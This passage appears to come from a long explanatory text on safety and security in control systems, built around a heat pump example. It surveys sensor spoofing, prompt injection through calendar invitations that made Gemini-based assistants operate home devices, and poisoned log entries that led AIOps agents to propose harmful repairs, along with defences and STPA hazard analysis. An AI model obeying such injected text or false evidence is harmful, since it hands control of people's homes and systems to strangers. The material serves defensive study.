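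The simplest case is two thermometers in one room. The state is a single temperature, H is a column of two ones, and the best estimate is the average. At 20°C both read 20 and the residual is zero. Adding 3 to one thermometer gives readings of 23 and 20 and an estimate of 21.5, so each reading is 1.5 degrees from the estimate and the disagreement is visible. Adding 3 to both gives an estimate of 23 and leaves the residual at zero. The heat pump then lets the room cool to 17°C, where both thermometers read 20°C, and holds it there.

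A third thermometer can make matters worse if the attacker controls two of the three. The readings are then 23, 23 and 20, with an average of 22. The true reading is two degrees from the average, while the altered ones are each one degree from it. Software that discards the reading farthest from the average would discard the only true one.

The attacker has to know H, which depends on the grid's layout and the properties of its lines, and has to be able to change the right meters together. In a simulated grid with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that changing 10 meters was enough in most cases to shift one chosen part of the estimate by a chosen amount. Real grids are not exactly linear, so an attack calculated this way would leave some residual, and a large shift might be noticeable.

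One possible defence, based on the same algebra, is to protect some of the meters. If the attacker cannot alter a meter, its entry in Hc must be zero. In the living room, one protected thermometer is enough to force c to zero. A grid needs at least as many protected meters as it has unknowns, so about 300 of the 1,122, and the operator must choose ones whose readings alone determine the whole state.

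### Stickers on signs and lasers at the roadside

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether adversarial stickers on traffic signs could fool commercially available cars. They borrowed or rented four popular car models that read traffic signs. They designed the stickers using publicly available AI models and knew nothing about the cars' software, so the attacks required access only to the sign. Three published attacks, two public AI models and five pairings of car and sign gave 30 combinations, and they tested each three times at about 5 miles per hour in a sunny rooftop car park.

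In 28 of the 30 combinations, the sticker never hid the sign. In the other two, both with stop signs and the same car, it hid the sign in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. Three runs per combination is very few, since a sticker that works half the time would fail all three one time in eight, but the 28 failures together are much stronger evidence than any one alone. The low speed may have helped the cars by giving them more time to recognise each sign.

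One reason for the failures seems to be memory. After detecting a sign for one second, three of the four cars still had it in memory a minute later and cleared it only after driving past its position. Suppose a car makes ten attempts to recognise a sign, and a sticker has a 90% probability of defeating each one. If the attempts are independent, the sticker defeats all ten in only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of cases. Memory helps an attacker who uses a false sign, because the car needs to recognise it only once. A poster with only a 10% probability of being recognised as a sign at each attempt succeeds at least once in 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, of cases.

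But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because all six attacks on the one car without it failed, and the two attacks that worked were both on a car with memory.

Attacks on lidar take more equipment but have given more consistent results. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues placed a laser device beside a private road and aimed it at the lidar on an approaching car, starting from 110 metres away. They didn't need access to the car, but they had to know the height of the lidar and have a clear line of sight and a flat, straight road. They made four runs at each of six speeds. At 60 kilometres per hour, with one type of lidar, the attack hid a pedestrian from the detection software at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is roughly its braking distance.

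A second lidar marks its own pulses so that it can recognise their reflections. Under a modified attack, the software missed a pedestrian 100% of the time at 50 to 70 metres and 50% of the time at 20 to 30 metres. The 50% result is not evidence that the attack worked at the shorter range, because the software missed the pedestrian about half the time there without any attack.

A person was driving in these tests, but Sato and colleagues also attacked a small vehicle that Autoware was driving. The vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car in a run without the attack, but ran into it under attack, at up to 5 kilometres per hour. At up to 15 kilometres per hour, it stopped for a wall that did not exist. These results are demonstrations rather than success rates, and the vehicle apparently had no camera to check the lidar readings against. The researchers think a crash at high speed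 is very likely to be feasible, but the evidence comes from two separate experiments, one with a fast car under human control and one with a self-driving vehicle at walking pace.

### False positions

A vehicle can also use lidar to find its own position, by matching each scan to a map. An error of less than a metre can put a car across a lane marking. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world attack on lidar positioning in a robot travelling a long distance. Older attacks often failed in city streets and inside buildings, where the lidar has many distinctive shapes to match. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) raised the success rate there by changing the false points over time.

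They also present a defence that compares the lidar's position with one calculated from inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's own acceleration and rotation. It detected the attacks accurately and reduced the position error. The inertial sensors serve the same purpose as the protected thermometer, since a laser aimed at the lidar doesn't affect them. But a position calculated from them drifts over time, so a slow enough false shift might be mistaken for drift.

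Attackers can spoof satellite receivers from a distance. Using this to steer a vehicle precisely is difficult, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks. The attacker can often control the false position only to within metres, and modern vehicles combine satellite positions with lidar and inertial measurements. Successful attackers wait until the vehicle is relying mostly on the satellite signal, or start with a small error and let it grow.

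A position error too small to push a car off the road can still affect the car's other software. Zhang and colleagues shifted a car's estimated position by less than a metre in recorded driving data. In the case they present, the prediction model then forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car. They changed the data directly rather than transmitting a false signal, so the experiment tests only how the error spreads through the software.

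### From a fooled model to a harmful action

A car can still stop at a stop sign when its detector misses the sign in most images. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how often the detector missed the sign and whether the car stopped, for five combinations of sticker and detector. They filmed altered signs on a real road, then used the resulting detection rates in a driving simulator, with 10 runs at each of three speeds. The most effective sticker made its detector miss the sign 71% of the time, but the simulated car stopped properly in every run with every sticker.

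Part of this result comes from how researchers calculated the 71%. They averaged the miss rate over nine distance bands, most of them too far away for this detector to see any sign.

| Distance to the sign | Unaltered sign detected | Altered sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5 to 10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10 to 15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15 to 20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20 to 25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
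| 25 to 45 m (four bands) | 0% | 0% |

By the same average, the detector missed the unaltered sign 66% of the time, so the sticker added only about five percentage points. Most of its effect came within the last five metres, when the car had already detected the sign and begun to brake. The other stickers also had little effect at the distances that mattered for braking. With one of them, the detector still recognised the sign 90% of the time at 15 to 20 metres, just before a car at 30 miles per hour has to start braking.

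When the researchers redesigned the sticker attacks to account for the car's braking distance and the size of the sign in its camera image, the rate of stop-sign violations rose by about 70 percentage points. The earlier stickers' failure to affect the car therefore did not show that it was safe.

### How tracking, sensor fusion and movement change the outcome

Driving software tracks objects from one image to the next, which usually removes brief errors. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) examined cars that share sensor data, where one participant is an attacker who sends false data. In some cases the victim's car braked for a phantom car, or hit an obstacle at 12 to 14 kilometres per hour because the false data had hidden it. In others the tracking software removed almost all of the error. One phantom car remained after both tracking and prediction, but it was far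 enough ahead that the planning software did not need to brake.

Tracking can also enlarge an error. Zhang and colleagues changed a nearby car's label to motorcycle for half a second, and the software discarded the car's track and predicted path. Uber's test car in Tempe had lost the pedestrian's history in a similar way without any attacker. Prediction can also make a distant phantom dangerous if the software predicts that it will move into the vehicle's path. This helps attackers because lidar spoofing is harder at close range. But such a deception is difficult to sustain over many images, and some driving systems skip prediction for objects that barely move.

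Sensor fusion, which combines several kinds of sensor, makes most attacks harder. If a laser removes a pedestrian from the lidar data, the camera may still detect the person. Researchers have rarely tested how much this helps. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or positioning were tested on a system with sensor fusion. Sensor fusion also adds a way to cause errors. When Zhang and colleagues delayed lidar data by one second, software that combined lidar and camera images missed a vehicle only 10 metres ahead.

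A moving car normally leaves an adversarial pattern behind within seconds, so an attacker can gain by moving with the car. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) put a picture of a red flower on the T-shirts of simulated pedestrians and altered it so that a detector would tend to detect a stop sign. The researchers needed no access to the car's model, but they did imitate its camera settings. They ran each set-up 10 times at a junction with no stop sign.

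When one pedestrian stood still in the altered shirt, the driving model detected a stop sign about 18 times per run, compared with 10 for a plain shirt, but the car never stopped. Two pedestrians who each wore half of the picture had no effect on the car when they stood still. When they walked beside the car and stayed in view, it stopped in 5 of 10 runs.

The experiment is stronger evidence for the effect of movement than for the effect of altering the flower. Two walking pedestrians with the unaltered flower on their shirts stopped the car in 3 of 10 runs, while two in plain shirts stopped it in 1. If the altered and unaltered flowers were equally effective, the altered one would still come out ahead by at least two runs about a third of the time by chance. The result also comes from a single driving model, the only one of 27 candidates that reacted correctly to stop signs.

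*Beyond Crash* (2026) instead puts the pattern on a display mounted on a car that drives in front of the victim. The attacking car monitors how the victim responds and changes the display accordingly. In simulation, the attack led the victim to a destination of the attacker's choice on 34 of 39 pairs of routes. This control loop lets the attacker correct a deception that is not working as intended. A printed sticker cannot be adjusted this way, so tests with stickers may underestimate what a well-equipped attacker could achieve.

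These results are hard to apply to other vehicles. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) therefore calls for tests on real hardware in which the car reacts to what it perceives. It cites an earlier attack that did affect driving, in which patterns on the road surface made an automatic lane-centring system steer out of its lane before a driver could react.

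### Interference outside the laboratory

Nearly all the evidence on cameras and lidar comes from researchers. A lack of known attacks would be weak evidence of safety, because a car that brakes for an object that isn't there leaves investigators little to find. On the other hand, Sato and colleagues describe their equipment as costly, and someone who only wanted to hurt a passenger could throw a rock. They suggest that an attacker might instead want to damage the reputation of driverless services.

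Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, recorded normal sensor readings at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz and replayed them to the monitoring system while it damaged the centrifuges. The replayed readings agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the attack.

Interference with satellite navigation is common near war zones, and airline crews have encountered it regularly since 2023. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, so the receiver loses its position and the crew can see that something is wrong. Spoofing gives the receiver a plausible but false position. Spoofing has set off terrain warnings in aircraft at cruising height, because the warning system looks up the false position on its map of the ground.

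Satellite signals are very weak when they reach the Earth, so one transmitter can affect every receiver for many kilometres around without aiming at any of them, whereas a lidar attack has to hit one small sensor on a moving car. Much of the interference seems to be meant for drones and missiles, and to reach airliners only because they are nearby. The number of affected flights is therefore a poor measure of how easily someone could steer a particular aircraft off course. Crews also have inertial navigation, radio beacons on the ground and air traffic controllers with radar, so a false position seldom leads to an accident.

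Interference has a greater effect where a procedure depends on satellites alone. In April 2024, two Finnair flights to Tartu in Estonia turned back to Helsinki because interference prevented them from using the satellite-based approach to the airport. Finnair suspended the route for about a month and resumed it once Tartu had an approach that did not need satellite signals.

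## AI components as a route for attackers

Falsifying a sensor's readings changes one input to a controller. An attacker may be able to do more through the connections that deliver a product's software, settings and messages. Some of these connections exist only because the product contains an AI component.

### The heat pump's attack surface

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an outsider could put data or commands in, or take data out. A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass from a less trusted source to a more trusted part of the system. These boundaries do not coincide with the walls of the house. The pump takes commands from the maker's servers, which may be hundreds of kilometres away, while a text message on the family's own phone may come from a stranger.

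Apart from its sensors, the heat pump has five important entry points.

| Entry point | Who can normally use it | What an attacker could change |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that the assistant reads | Anyone with the family's address or number | The target temperature in one home |
| Cloud account | The family | Settings and schedules in one home |
| Maintenance access | Installers and the maker's engineers | Compressor limits in the homes they serve |
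| Update channel | The maker's release team | All software in every home |
| Training data | Every household with a pump | The next model in every home |

A sensible design gives fewer people access to the entry points that allow more damage, but training data does not follow this rule. An attacker who controlled 50 pumps would have only 0.05% of the homes, too few to shift the model's average behaviour. But if only 200 other homes had recorded a night of −12°C, the attacker would supply a fifth of the data for such nights. A digital signature on the update would not reveal the problem, because the maker would sign the altered model.

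CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which eight other security agencies co-wrote, warns that AI can open new paths from the internet into industrial equipment. Some devices with built-in AI need a connection to function, so the agencies advise buyers to ask whether a product can work without one. They add that operating data collected in one place can help an attacker plan a more precise attack.

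### Why a language model that reads strangers' text is a special case

An ordinary phone app can display the message "turn the heating up to 30°C" without changing the temperature, because the code that displays messages is separate from the code that controls the heating. A language model, however, receives the maker's rules, the owner's request and a stranger's message as one sequence of text. Developers train models to ignore instructions in material they are only supposed to read, but this learned behaviour sometimes fails, and attackers exploit these failures through prompt injection.

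Databases had a similar weakness, where text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. Language models have no equally dependable way to separate commands from other text. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, a paper by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues for a 2026 security conference, describes prompt injection as an open problem with no reliable solution for every setting.

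The attack also depends on the assistant's authority. A stranger cannot set the heat pump's temperature, but the assistant can, because the owner has given it permission. If the stranger's message steers the assistant, the pump receives a valid command from an authorised account, and its records look normal. The attack works only if the model reads untrusted text, has the authority to act, and faces no independent check before the action, so removing any one of these conditions stops it.

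### Calendar invitations that operated household devices

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked assistants that run on Google's Gemini model, using the real products with their own accounts and devices. They put instructions for the model in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked about upcoming events, the assistant read the title, and later in the conversation it switched on a boiler, turned on the lights or opened a window. The attacker needed only the victim's email address, although a strict calendar setting could block a stranger's invitation.

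Google had built in some separation between agents. One model coordinated several specialised agents, including one for the calendar and one for the home. Only the coordinator could start another agent, and each agent's working text stayed private. But the calendar agent had to report its answer to the coordinator, and that answer included the invitation's title, so the instructions in the title crossed the trust boundary.

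The researchers list 14 scenarios, including deleted appointments, leaked emails and a video call that showed the user to the attacker, and rate 10 of them as high risk or worse. They give no success rates, so the results show that the attacks were possible but not how often they worked.

Those ratings depend partly on a likelihood score, the average of six factors that each run from 0 to 3. Most of the attacks score about 2.5, which counts as very likely. With five proposed safeguards, the researchers estimate the factors at 1, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2, which average 1.17, just below the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". The safeguards would probably help, but the lower rating is fragile. If attackers needed slightly less knowledge of the safeguards than the researchers assume, one factor would rise by a point, the average would be 1.33, and the risk of an opened window would go back from medium to high.

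The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. By June, the company had started asking users to confirm more of the sensitive actions, made its handling of web links stricter and added classifiers that look for injected instructions. In its summary, Google mentions extensive internal testing but gives no figures. It also calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on its products.

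Requiring a person to approve the model's actions, such as opening a window, helps as long as the person reads each request. Someone who has approved 200 harmless requests may approve the next one without reading it, much as operators of automated cars stop watching the road.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) analyses the 2025 calendar attack as a series of stages like those of conventional malicious software: getting in, gaining more authority, remaining in place and causing the harm. The attack was weakest at remaining in place, because the instructions took effect only if the assistant retrieved the calendar event containing them. A defender can interrupt the sequence at any stage, so a classifier that misses some injections is still useful if the home agent also requires confirmation. The paper does not include a new test of Google's safeguards.

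### False evidence in computer logs

Companies also use language models to run computer systems. When an alarm goes off, an AI agent reads the system's logs, looks for the cause and proposes a repair. Schneier (2025) notes in *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* that some of these tools apply the repair automatically. Logs often contain text from outside, such as a name that somebody typed into a login form, so a single line can mix trusted and untrusted text even though the log looks like internal data.

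Pasquini and colleagues tested whether an outsider could exploit this. They used three test applications (a social network, a shop and a hotel booking service), two agent designs, two OpenAI models and three harmful repairs. The repairs were installing software from an untrusted source, going back to a version with a known flaw, and weakening a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 trials. The simulated attacker had no special access and used only the public side of each application. A trial counted as a success if the agent proposed the repair the attacker wanted.

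The attack succeeded in 90% of trials. Another language model judged the outcomes, which could have introduced errors, but the researchers checked 20 trials by hand and found none.

Ordinary prompt injections failed in all of about 30 further trials, even in the set-up that had been easiest to attack. The agent recognised more than half of them as malicious. The successful text gave a plausible but false explanation of a fault and a repair that seemed to follow from it, without ordering the agent to do anything. The attack is therefore more like a spoofed thermometer reading than a hidden command. Perfectly separating instructions from data would not stop it, because an agent has to rely on the logs to diagnose faults.

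The agent sometimes made the deception more convincing by adding correct details about the system, such as the exact version of a program, to the attacker's false diagnosis. An engineer reviewing the proposal would have seen true facts that an outsider was unlikely to know.

The 90% figure does not apply to the systems of late 2026. It comes from tests of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are now old, and attackers succeeded less often against the newer GPT-4.1 (84%) than against GPT-4o (96%). But attackers can try repeatedly, and a better model that was fooled only one time in ten would still be fooled at least once in 20 independent attempts about 88% of the time.

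Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence. Before the agent goes into service, a program finds every place in the logs where outsiders' text can appear. A filter then replaces that text with a neutral label such as "User 12". The three applications needed 228 templates in all. None of the attacks succeeded when repeated with the filter in place, and the agents did their normal work about as well as before.

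This is a strong result, but the test favoured the defence. The filter's set-up used the same search program that the attack used to find entry points, so the test could hardly expose any that the program misses. The method also relies on repair agents seldom needing the text that outsiders wrote. It cannot work for a household assistant, whose owner wants to hear what messages say.

Limiting what the agent can do may be more practical in such cases. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system for cloud engineering that checks the agent's identity, gives it narrow permissions and isolates its work. In an evaluation, every run ended in either a verified installation or a recorded failure after a limited number of attempts. This is good evidence that the agent behaves in an orderly way, but weaker evidence that the system would withstand someone trying to mislead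 the agent.

### Written instructions in a camera's view

A model that interprets camera images can also read the words in them, so a sign or a printed page could carry instructions to a robot or a vehicle. The words mainly have to be legible, unlike an adversarial sticker, which has to exploit quirks in what a detector has learned. Pasquini and colleagues cite a related experiment in which pop-up windows misled agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. Nassi and colleagues warn about language models in cars and humanoid robots, but they tested neither.

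The danger depends largely on what the model can output. A detector that can output only one of 80 labels may mistake a poster for a stop sign, but it cannot pass the poster's text to the rest of the system, as a language model that writes a driving plan can. A safer design would let the language model choose only from a short list of manoeuvres and have conventional software check each choice against the lidar data. Words on a sign might still make the vehicle stop or take a wrong turn, but they could not easily make it drive into an obstacle that the lidar had detected.

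### The attack on French supermarket refrigerators

On 11 and 12 October 2026, attackers raised the temperature in refrigerators across France. They took remote control of the refrigeration at about 700 shops and caused at least 15 fires and tens of millions of euros of damage, according to *Iranian hackers turned up the heat on French supermarket freezers, says France* (Cluley, 2026). *France says Iran behind 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on fridges* (Al-Monitor, 2026) reports that some supermarkets had to throw away all their perishable food.

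France blames a hacking unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards for the cyberattacks on refrigerators. Iranian officials call the accusation "baseless and biased", according to ABC News' *What to know about 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on refrigerators in France* (2026). No AI component is known to have been involved. The attackers reached controllers that accept commands over a network, and the equipment presumably carried out those commands.

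The heat pumps would be open to the same kind of attack even if the maker replaced the learned model with a hand-written rule, because anyone who took over the maker's cloud service could still turn off all 100,000 pumps. On the 0°C evening, that would remove about 133 megawatts of demand from the grid at once and leave the houses to cool.

### The Binance theft

Later that month, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and one of the company's own AI tools helped them. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the company's incident report:

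1. In June, an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were.
2. In September, a false recruiter approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malicious software.
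3. On 20 October, the attackers used this engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of the systems of two wallet developers.
4. On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that authorises transfers. Within four minutes they had drained one currency from five wallets, and they then moved on to others.

The FBI attributes the theft to a North Korean group, which North Korea denies.

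The day after the theft, before Binance had published its account, the commentator Eric Schiffer saw the theft as the start of a "bloodbath of AI hacking" (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*). In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, drew a different conclusion from that account. Segal thought the attack was new because the victim had AI, not because the attacker did. Segal said "none of it required a model" about the other steps, which were a poisoned software package, a false recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission.

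Segal's reading fits the published sequence better than Schiffer's. The attackers could still have used AI, since either a model or a person could have written the recruiter's messages. Segal's company sells a product that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so Segal also has a commercial interest in fake interviews. But most of the advice in the interview doesn't require the product. Segal recommends running unknown code only on a disposable virtual machine and promising employees in advance that they can report such a mistake without punishment.

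Neither Segal nor Constantin explains how the attackers used the AI tool. They may have deceived it with text, or they may have given it orders from a computer that it already trusted. The second possibility would be stolen authority rather than prompt injection, and the remedy would be to give the tool fewer permissions. Binance has since taken a similar approach with its staff. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* (2026), the exchange is restricting their access to sensitive information after loosening some permissions during its push to adopt AI.

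### Whether AI adds a new kind of vulnerability

One way to test the claim is to ask whether each attack would have worked without the AI component.

| Attack | Would it have worked without AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar invitations | No | An ordinary calendar only displays the title |
| False evidence in logs | Sometimes | A tired engineer might also believe it, but a fixed script would not read it |
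| French refrigerators | Yes | The attackers needed only remote control of the equipment |
| Binance theft | Unclear | The attackers already controlled an engineer's computer |

The calendar attack resembles an old fraud in which swindlers send forged letters to secretaries who can sign on their employer's behalf. AI components add a new risk, because the same ordinary text can become a command in many homes. Two secretaries may react differently to the same letter, whereas copies of a model share their weaknesses. An attacker who finds a message that works on one copy can therefore send it to everybody, and Nassi and colleagues note that attacking more people takes hardly any extra effort.

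Existing authority mostly limits the damage it can do. If a message sent to every household fooled the assistant in one home in ten, it could turn off about 13 megawatts of heating on the 0°C evening, a tenth of what an intruder in the maker's cloud service could turn off. The heating would not all go off at once, because each assistant would have to read the message first. A maker with a limited security budget should probably protect the cloud service and the update channel first, then restrict the assistant to temperatures between, say, 17°C and 23°C.

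In their guidance, CISA and its partners similarly say that access control, encryption and auditing are still necessary, and that prompt injection is an additional risk. They also conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment.

### Defences that an attacker can set off

Binance is increasing its spending on AI-enabled detection, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*. Such tools can react faster than people, but anyone who can trigger an automatic defence can make it act when it shouldn't. If a website locks an account after five wrong passwords, a stranger can lock the owner out by guessing wrong five times. If a heat pump shuts down whenever it detects leaking refrigerant, someone who can fake a leak can turn off the heating.

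The harm depends on how many devices the response affects. If the maker's security software disconnects all 100,000 pumps from the cloud once 1% of them report suspicious commands, an attacker can disconnect the whole fleet by faking reports from 1,000 pumps. If the software disconnects only the pumps that report a problem, the same false reports disconnect only those 1,000.

The narrower rule is worse against a real intrusion that spreads from pump to pump. If the number of affected pumps doubles every minute, starting from one, it passes 1,000 after ten minutes, and the broad rule saves the other 99,000. Under the narrow rule, each pump might pass the intrusion on before it is disconnected, and the whole fleet would be affected after about 17 minutes. The maker can reduce this conflict by making disconnection less harmful. If a disconnected pump keeps heating by a simple local rule, an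 attacker has little reason to disconnect it.

An attacker can do more with a learned defence than with a fixed threshold, because false evidence can influence which response the defence chooses. In the experiment by Pasquini and colleagues, the attacker could also cause the errors that raised the alarm, and so influence both when the repair agent started and what it read. The researchers expect similar attacks to work on AI tools that investigate security incidents. Earlier work had steered automatic cyber defences with false signals, but assumed an attacker who had already broken into part of the system.

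*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides guarantees for a defence whose attacker can falsify some of its signals. These guarantees hold only if at least one source of information remains trustworthy, like the protected thermometer in the living room. Before relying on them, an operator would have to identify a source that an intruder could not reach.

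Attackers can also exhaust a defensive agent's resources. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025, since updated) reports that Luo and colleagues (2026) tested 20 popular open-source agents for this weakness and found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of them. A company that relies on an agent with such a flaw for incident response could lose that response at the start of an attack.

Requiring a person to approve every block would prevent some of this, but it may be too slow, since the Binance thieves emptied their first five wallets in four minutes. A reasonable compromise is to automate responses that are brief and easy to reverse, such as a ten-minute pause on large transfers, and to leave longer shutdowns to people. The pause also needs a limit on how often it can repeat, or an attacker could block large transfers all day by triggering it every ten minutes.

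## System-theoretic process analysis, step by step

The heat pump's maker wants to find the pump's hazards before selling the first one. Engineers call this hazard analysis, and Leveson says most of its methods are 50 to 70 years old. Three of the older methods are still in use, and each would find some of the heat pump's problems and probably miss others.

### Three older methods

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineer lists a system's parts and the ways each can fail, then works out what each failure would do to the whole system. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of two amplifiers connected in parallel. If one goes dead, the other still carries the signal, but if one short-circuits, the whole system stops. Each amplifier has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and 90% of failures only leave one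 amplifier dead, which does no harm by itself. The chance that a single failure stops the system is therefore about 2 in 10,000, compared with about 2 in 1,000 if every failure were counted as fatal.

For the heat pump, this method would find that a thermometer stuck at 23°C makes the controller turn down the heat in a cold room, while a thermometer that sends no reading triggers a fault code. The method would probably miss the jump in load at ten in the evening, when all 100,000 pumps end their pause together, because every part of every pump is working and the engineer has no failure to list.

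A fault tree starts from one unwanted event and works back to its causes. Suppose the event is that a living room falls below 17°C while someone is at home. The engineer lists the possible causes and joins them with "and" or "or". A long power cut is enough by itself, but a broken compressor is enough only if the family's plug-in heater is broken too. Engineers call a sufficient combination with no unneeded causes a minimal cut set, and a set with a single cause often points to a weakness in the design.

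The tree can also give a probability. Suppose that on any winter day the compressor is broken in 1 home in 500 and the plug-in heater in 1 in 200. If the failures are independent, both devices are broken in 1 home in 100,000, which is one of the maker's customers on an average winter day.

This tree would probably omit a text message that makes the voice assistant turn off the heating. As Stamatelatos and colleagues explain, a fault tree covers only faults that contribute to the chosen event and that the analyst considers realistic. An engineer thinking about compressors and power cuts may not consider the family's messages. A sudden change in grid load would need its own tree. The method works best when people already know which events to fear. For the Minuteman missile, analysts drew only three trees, two for different kinds of unwanted launch and one for accidental ignition of the motor.

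In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team looks for ways a system could deviate from what its designers intended. The method comes from industries that process fluids, such as chemicals. The team goes through the design part by part, states the intention for each part, and combines it with guide words such as NO, MORE, LESS, REVERSE, EARLY and LATE. These words come from the IEC's international standard *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). For the heat pump, applying LESS to the flow of water through the radiators would lead the team to a clogged filter. The water then carries away too little heat, a protective switch stops the compressor, and the house cools.

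The team would probably miss the evening when the frail woman's room cooled to 15°C during the pause. The designers intended the compressor to be off from five until ten, and it was, so the team would have no deviation to discuss. IEC doesn't include verifying the design intent in the study, but it asks the study leader to make sure beforehand that the intent is correct. It also asks the team to consider foreseeable abnormal conditions, so a good team might still think of an open window.

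### Step 1: losses and hazards

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) follows from Leveson's view of safety as a control problem. The analyst asks when each command could be dangerous, whether or not a part has failed. Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe the method's four steps in a handbook, and SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025) sets out what an analysis must contain.

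An analyst can start the analysis before a detailed design exists. This is an advantage because engineers make 70 to 90% of the design decisions that affect safety while a product is still a concept, according to a 1984 estimate that Leveson and Thomas cite.

The first step is to agree on the losses. For the heat pump, the maker, the residents and the grid operator might settle on three: injury or death in the home, a power cut, and damage to the house. In this example, the maker leaves out refrigerant leaks and stolen data. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to write such exclusions down so nobody later assumes the analysis covered them.

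The analyst then names the system-level hazards. Each must be a state that the designers can do something about and that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. A cold room qualifies, but cold weather does not, because the designers cannot change it. A stuck thermometer is only one cause of a cold room, so an analyst who listed it as a hazard could easily overlook the others.

| Hazard | State to prevent | Loss |
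|---|---|---|
| Cold room | Below 17°C while someone is at home | Injury or death |
| Hot room | Above 28°C while someone is at home | Injury or death |
| Load jump | The pumps' combined load changes by more than 10 megawatts in a minute | Power cut |
| Frozen pipes | Water in the heating circuit below 3°C | Damage to the house |

These limits are invented. A real maker would ask doctors what room temperatures are safe for frail residents and ask the grid operator about the load.

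Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards. Without such a limit, the list can grow very long. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used a language model to help apply a modified STPA to an app that recommends hiking trails. They identified 145 losses for 20 groups of people, deliberately including minor ones such as a lack of personalisation. From these they derived 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50, and they then designed controls for three of the 50.

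The analyst turns each hazard into a constraint, such as that the room must stay at 17°C or above while someone is at home. The analyst also writes down what must happen if the system breaks the constraint. For example, the house with the open windows loses 1 kilowatt for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. The pump can deliver at most 6 kilowatts of heat, so it can keep the room at most six degrees warmer than outdoors. On a 0°C evening, no software could hold the room at 17°C, so the system must also detect the cold room and alert somebody who can close the windows.

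### Step 2: the control structure

In the second step, the analyst draws a diagram of what controls what, usually with the greatest authority at the top. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. A table can hold most of the same information. In this table, the learned controller is the pump's computer, including both its forecasting model and its hand-written rule.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
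|---|---|---|
| Grid operator | Start or stop power stations; disconnect a district | Total load and frequency |
| Manufacturer's cloud | Install new software; set the pause times | Temperatures, compressor speeds and fault codes from every home |
| Resident | Set the target temperature, directly or through the assistant | Warmth of the room; the pump's display |
| Assistant | Set the target temperature | The pump's status |
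| Learned controller | Set the compressor's speed; pause the compressor | Room and water temperatures; the compressor's power draw |

The compressor is at the bottom of the structure because it carries out commands but gives none. Weather forecasts, electricity prices and the family's messages are neither commands nor feedback, so the analyst lists them as other inputs.

A price could also be classed as a command, since the retailer hopes it will change when the pumps run. Leveson and Thomas think that disagreements over such classifications seldom affect the result. If the analyst treats the price as a command, a late or missing price will come up in the third step; otherwise, it will come up in the fourth.

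Drawing the structure can reveal problems before the analyst goes any further. The manufacturer can switch 200 megawatts of compressors on and off but receives no information about the state of the grid. The grid operator has that information but cannot command the pumps, except by cutting off a whole district. The structure also doesn't specify which command the controller in the house should follow if the resident asks for more heat during a pause that the manufacturer has set.

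The analyst can find missing feedback by working back from a constraint. To keep the room at 17°C "while someone is at home", the controller needs a signal that shows whether anyone is there, and none of its sensors provides one. The maker could add a motion sensor, which would collect more private data and might miss a person asleep in bed. Or it could program the controller to treat the home as occupied unless the resident has entered a holiday. This would waste some heat, but heating an empty house is safer than leaving an occupied one cold.

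### Step 3: unsafe control actions

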